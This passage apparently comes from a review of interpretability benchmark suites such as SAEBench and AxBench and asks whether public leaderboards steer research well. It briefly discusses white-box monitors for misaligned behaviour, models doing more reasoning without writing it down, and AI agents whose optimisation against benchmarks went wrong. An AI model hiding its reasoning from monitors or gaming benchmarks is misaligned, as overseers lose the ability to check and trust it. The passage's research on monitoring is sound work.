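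SAEBench led some developers to build on Matryoshka SAEs, but the doubts about SCR and TPP make it less certain that this was progress. AxBench is a more encouraging example, because Jørgensen and Hansen followed up on its poor results for SAEs and found that better labels greatly improved steering for selected latents.

Direct evidence of harm is also limited. The searches by AI agents show that optimisation can go wrong, but not that leaderboards have diverted the field as a whole.

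Other pressures can change a field's direction at the same time. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team has moved from a long-term effort to understand models fully towards work likely to affect safety now or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey cites the growing need to investigate misaligned behaviour and the concern that models will do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

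Lindsey concludes that "improving, evaluating, and deploying" white-box monitors has become more urgent. This is a reason to test such monitors, but it leaves open whether to rank them publicly. Old comparisons can also go out of date, because a black-box baseline that won in 2025 may do worse on newer models if their written reasoning reveals less. Researchers can rerun a shared test on those models, but an old leaderboard would still show the black-box method on top.

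SAEBench appeared in December 2024, and AxBench, MIB and several negative results on SAEs followed in 2025, so a later shift in research could have several causes. A study of the suites' effects would have to separate them from other changes in the field. A 2024 citation study by Mosbach and colleagues is a useful starting point. Orgad and colleagues describe it as finding that most citations of interpretability papers credited ideas rather than changes to training, architecture or evaluation. Researchers could repeat the count for later papers and compare topics that gained a suite with similar topics that did not. They would also need to test the resulting tools on new problems, because a suite could increase citations without improving the tools.
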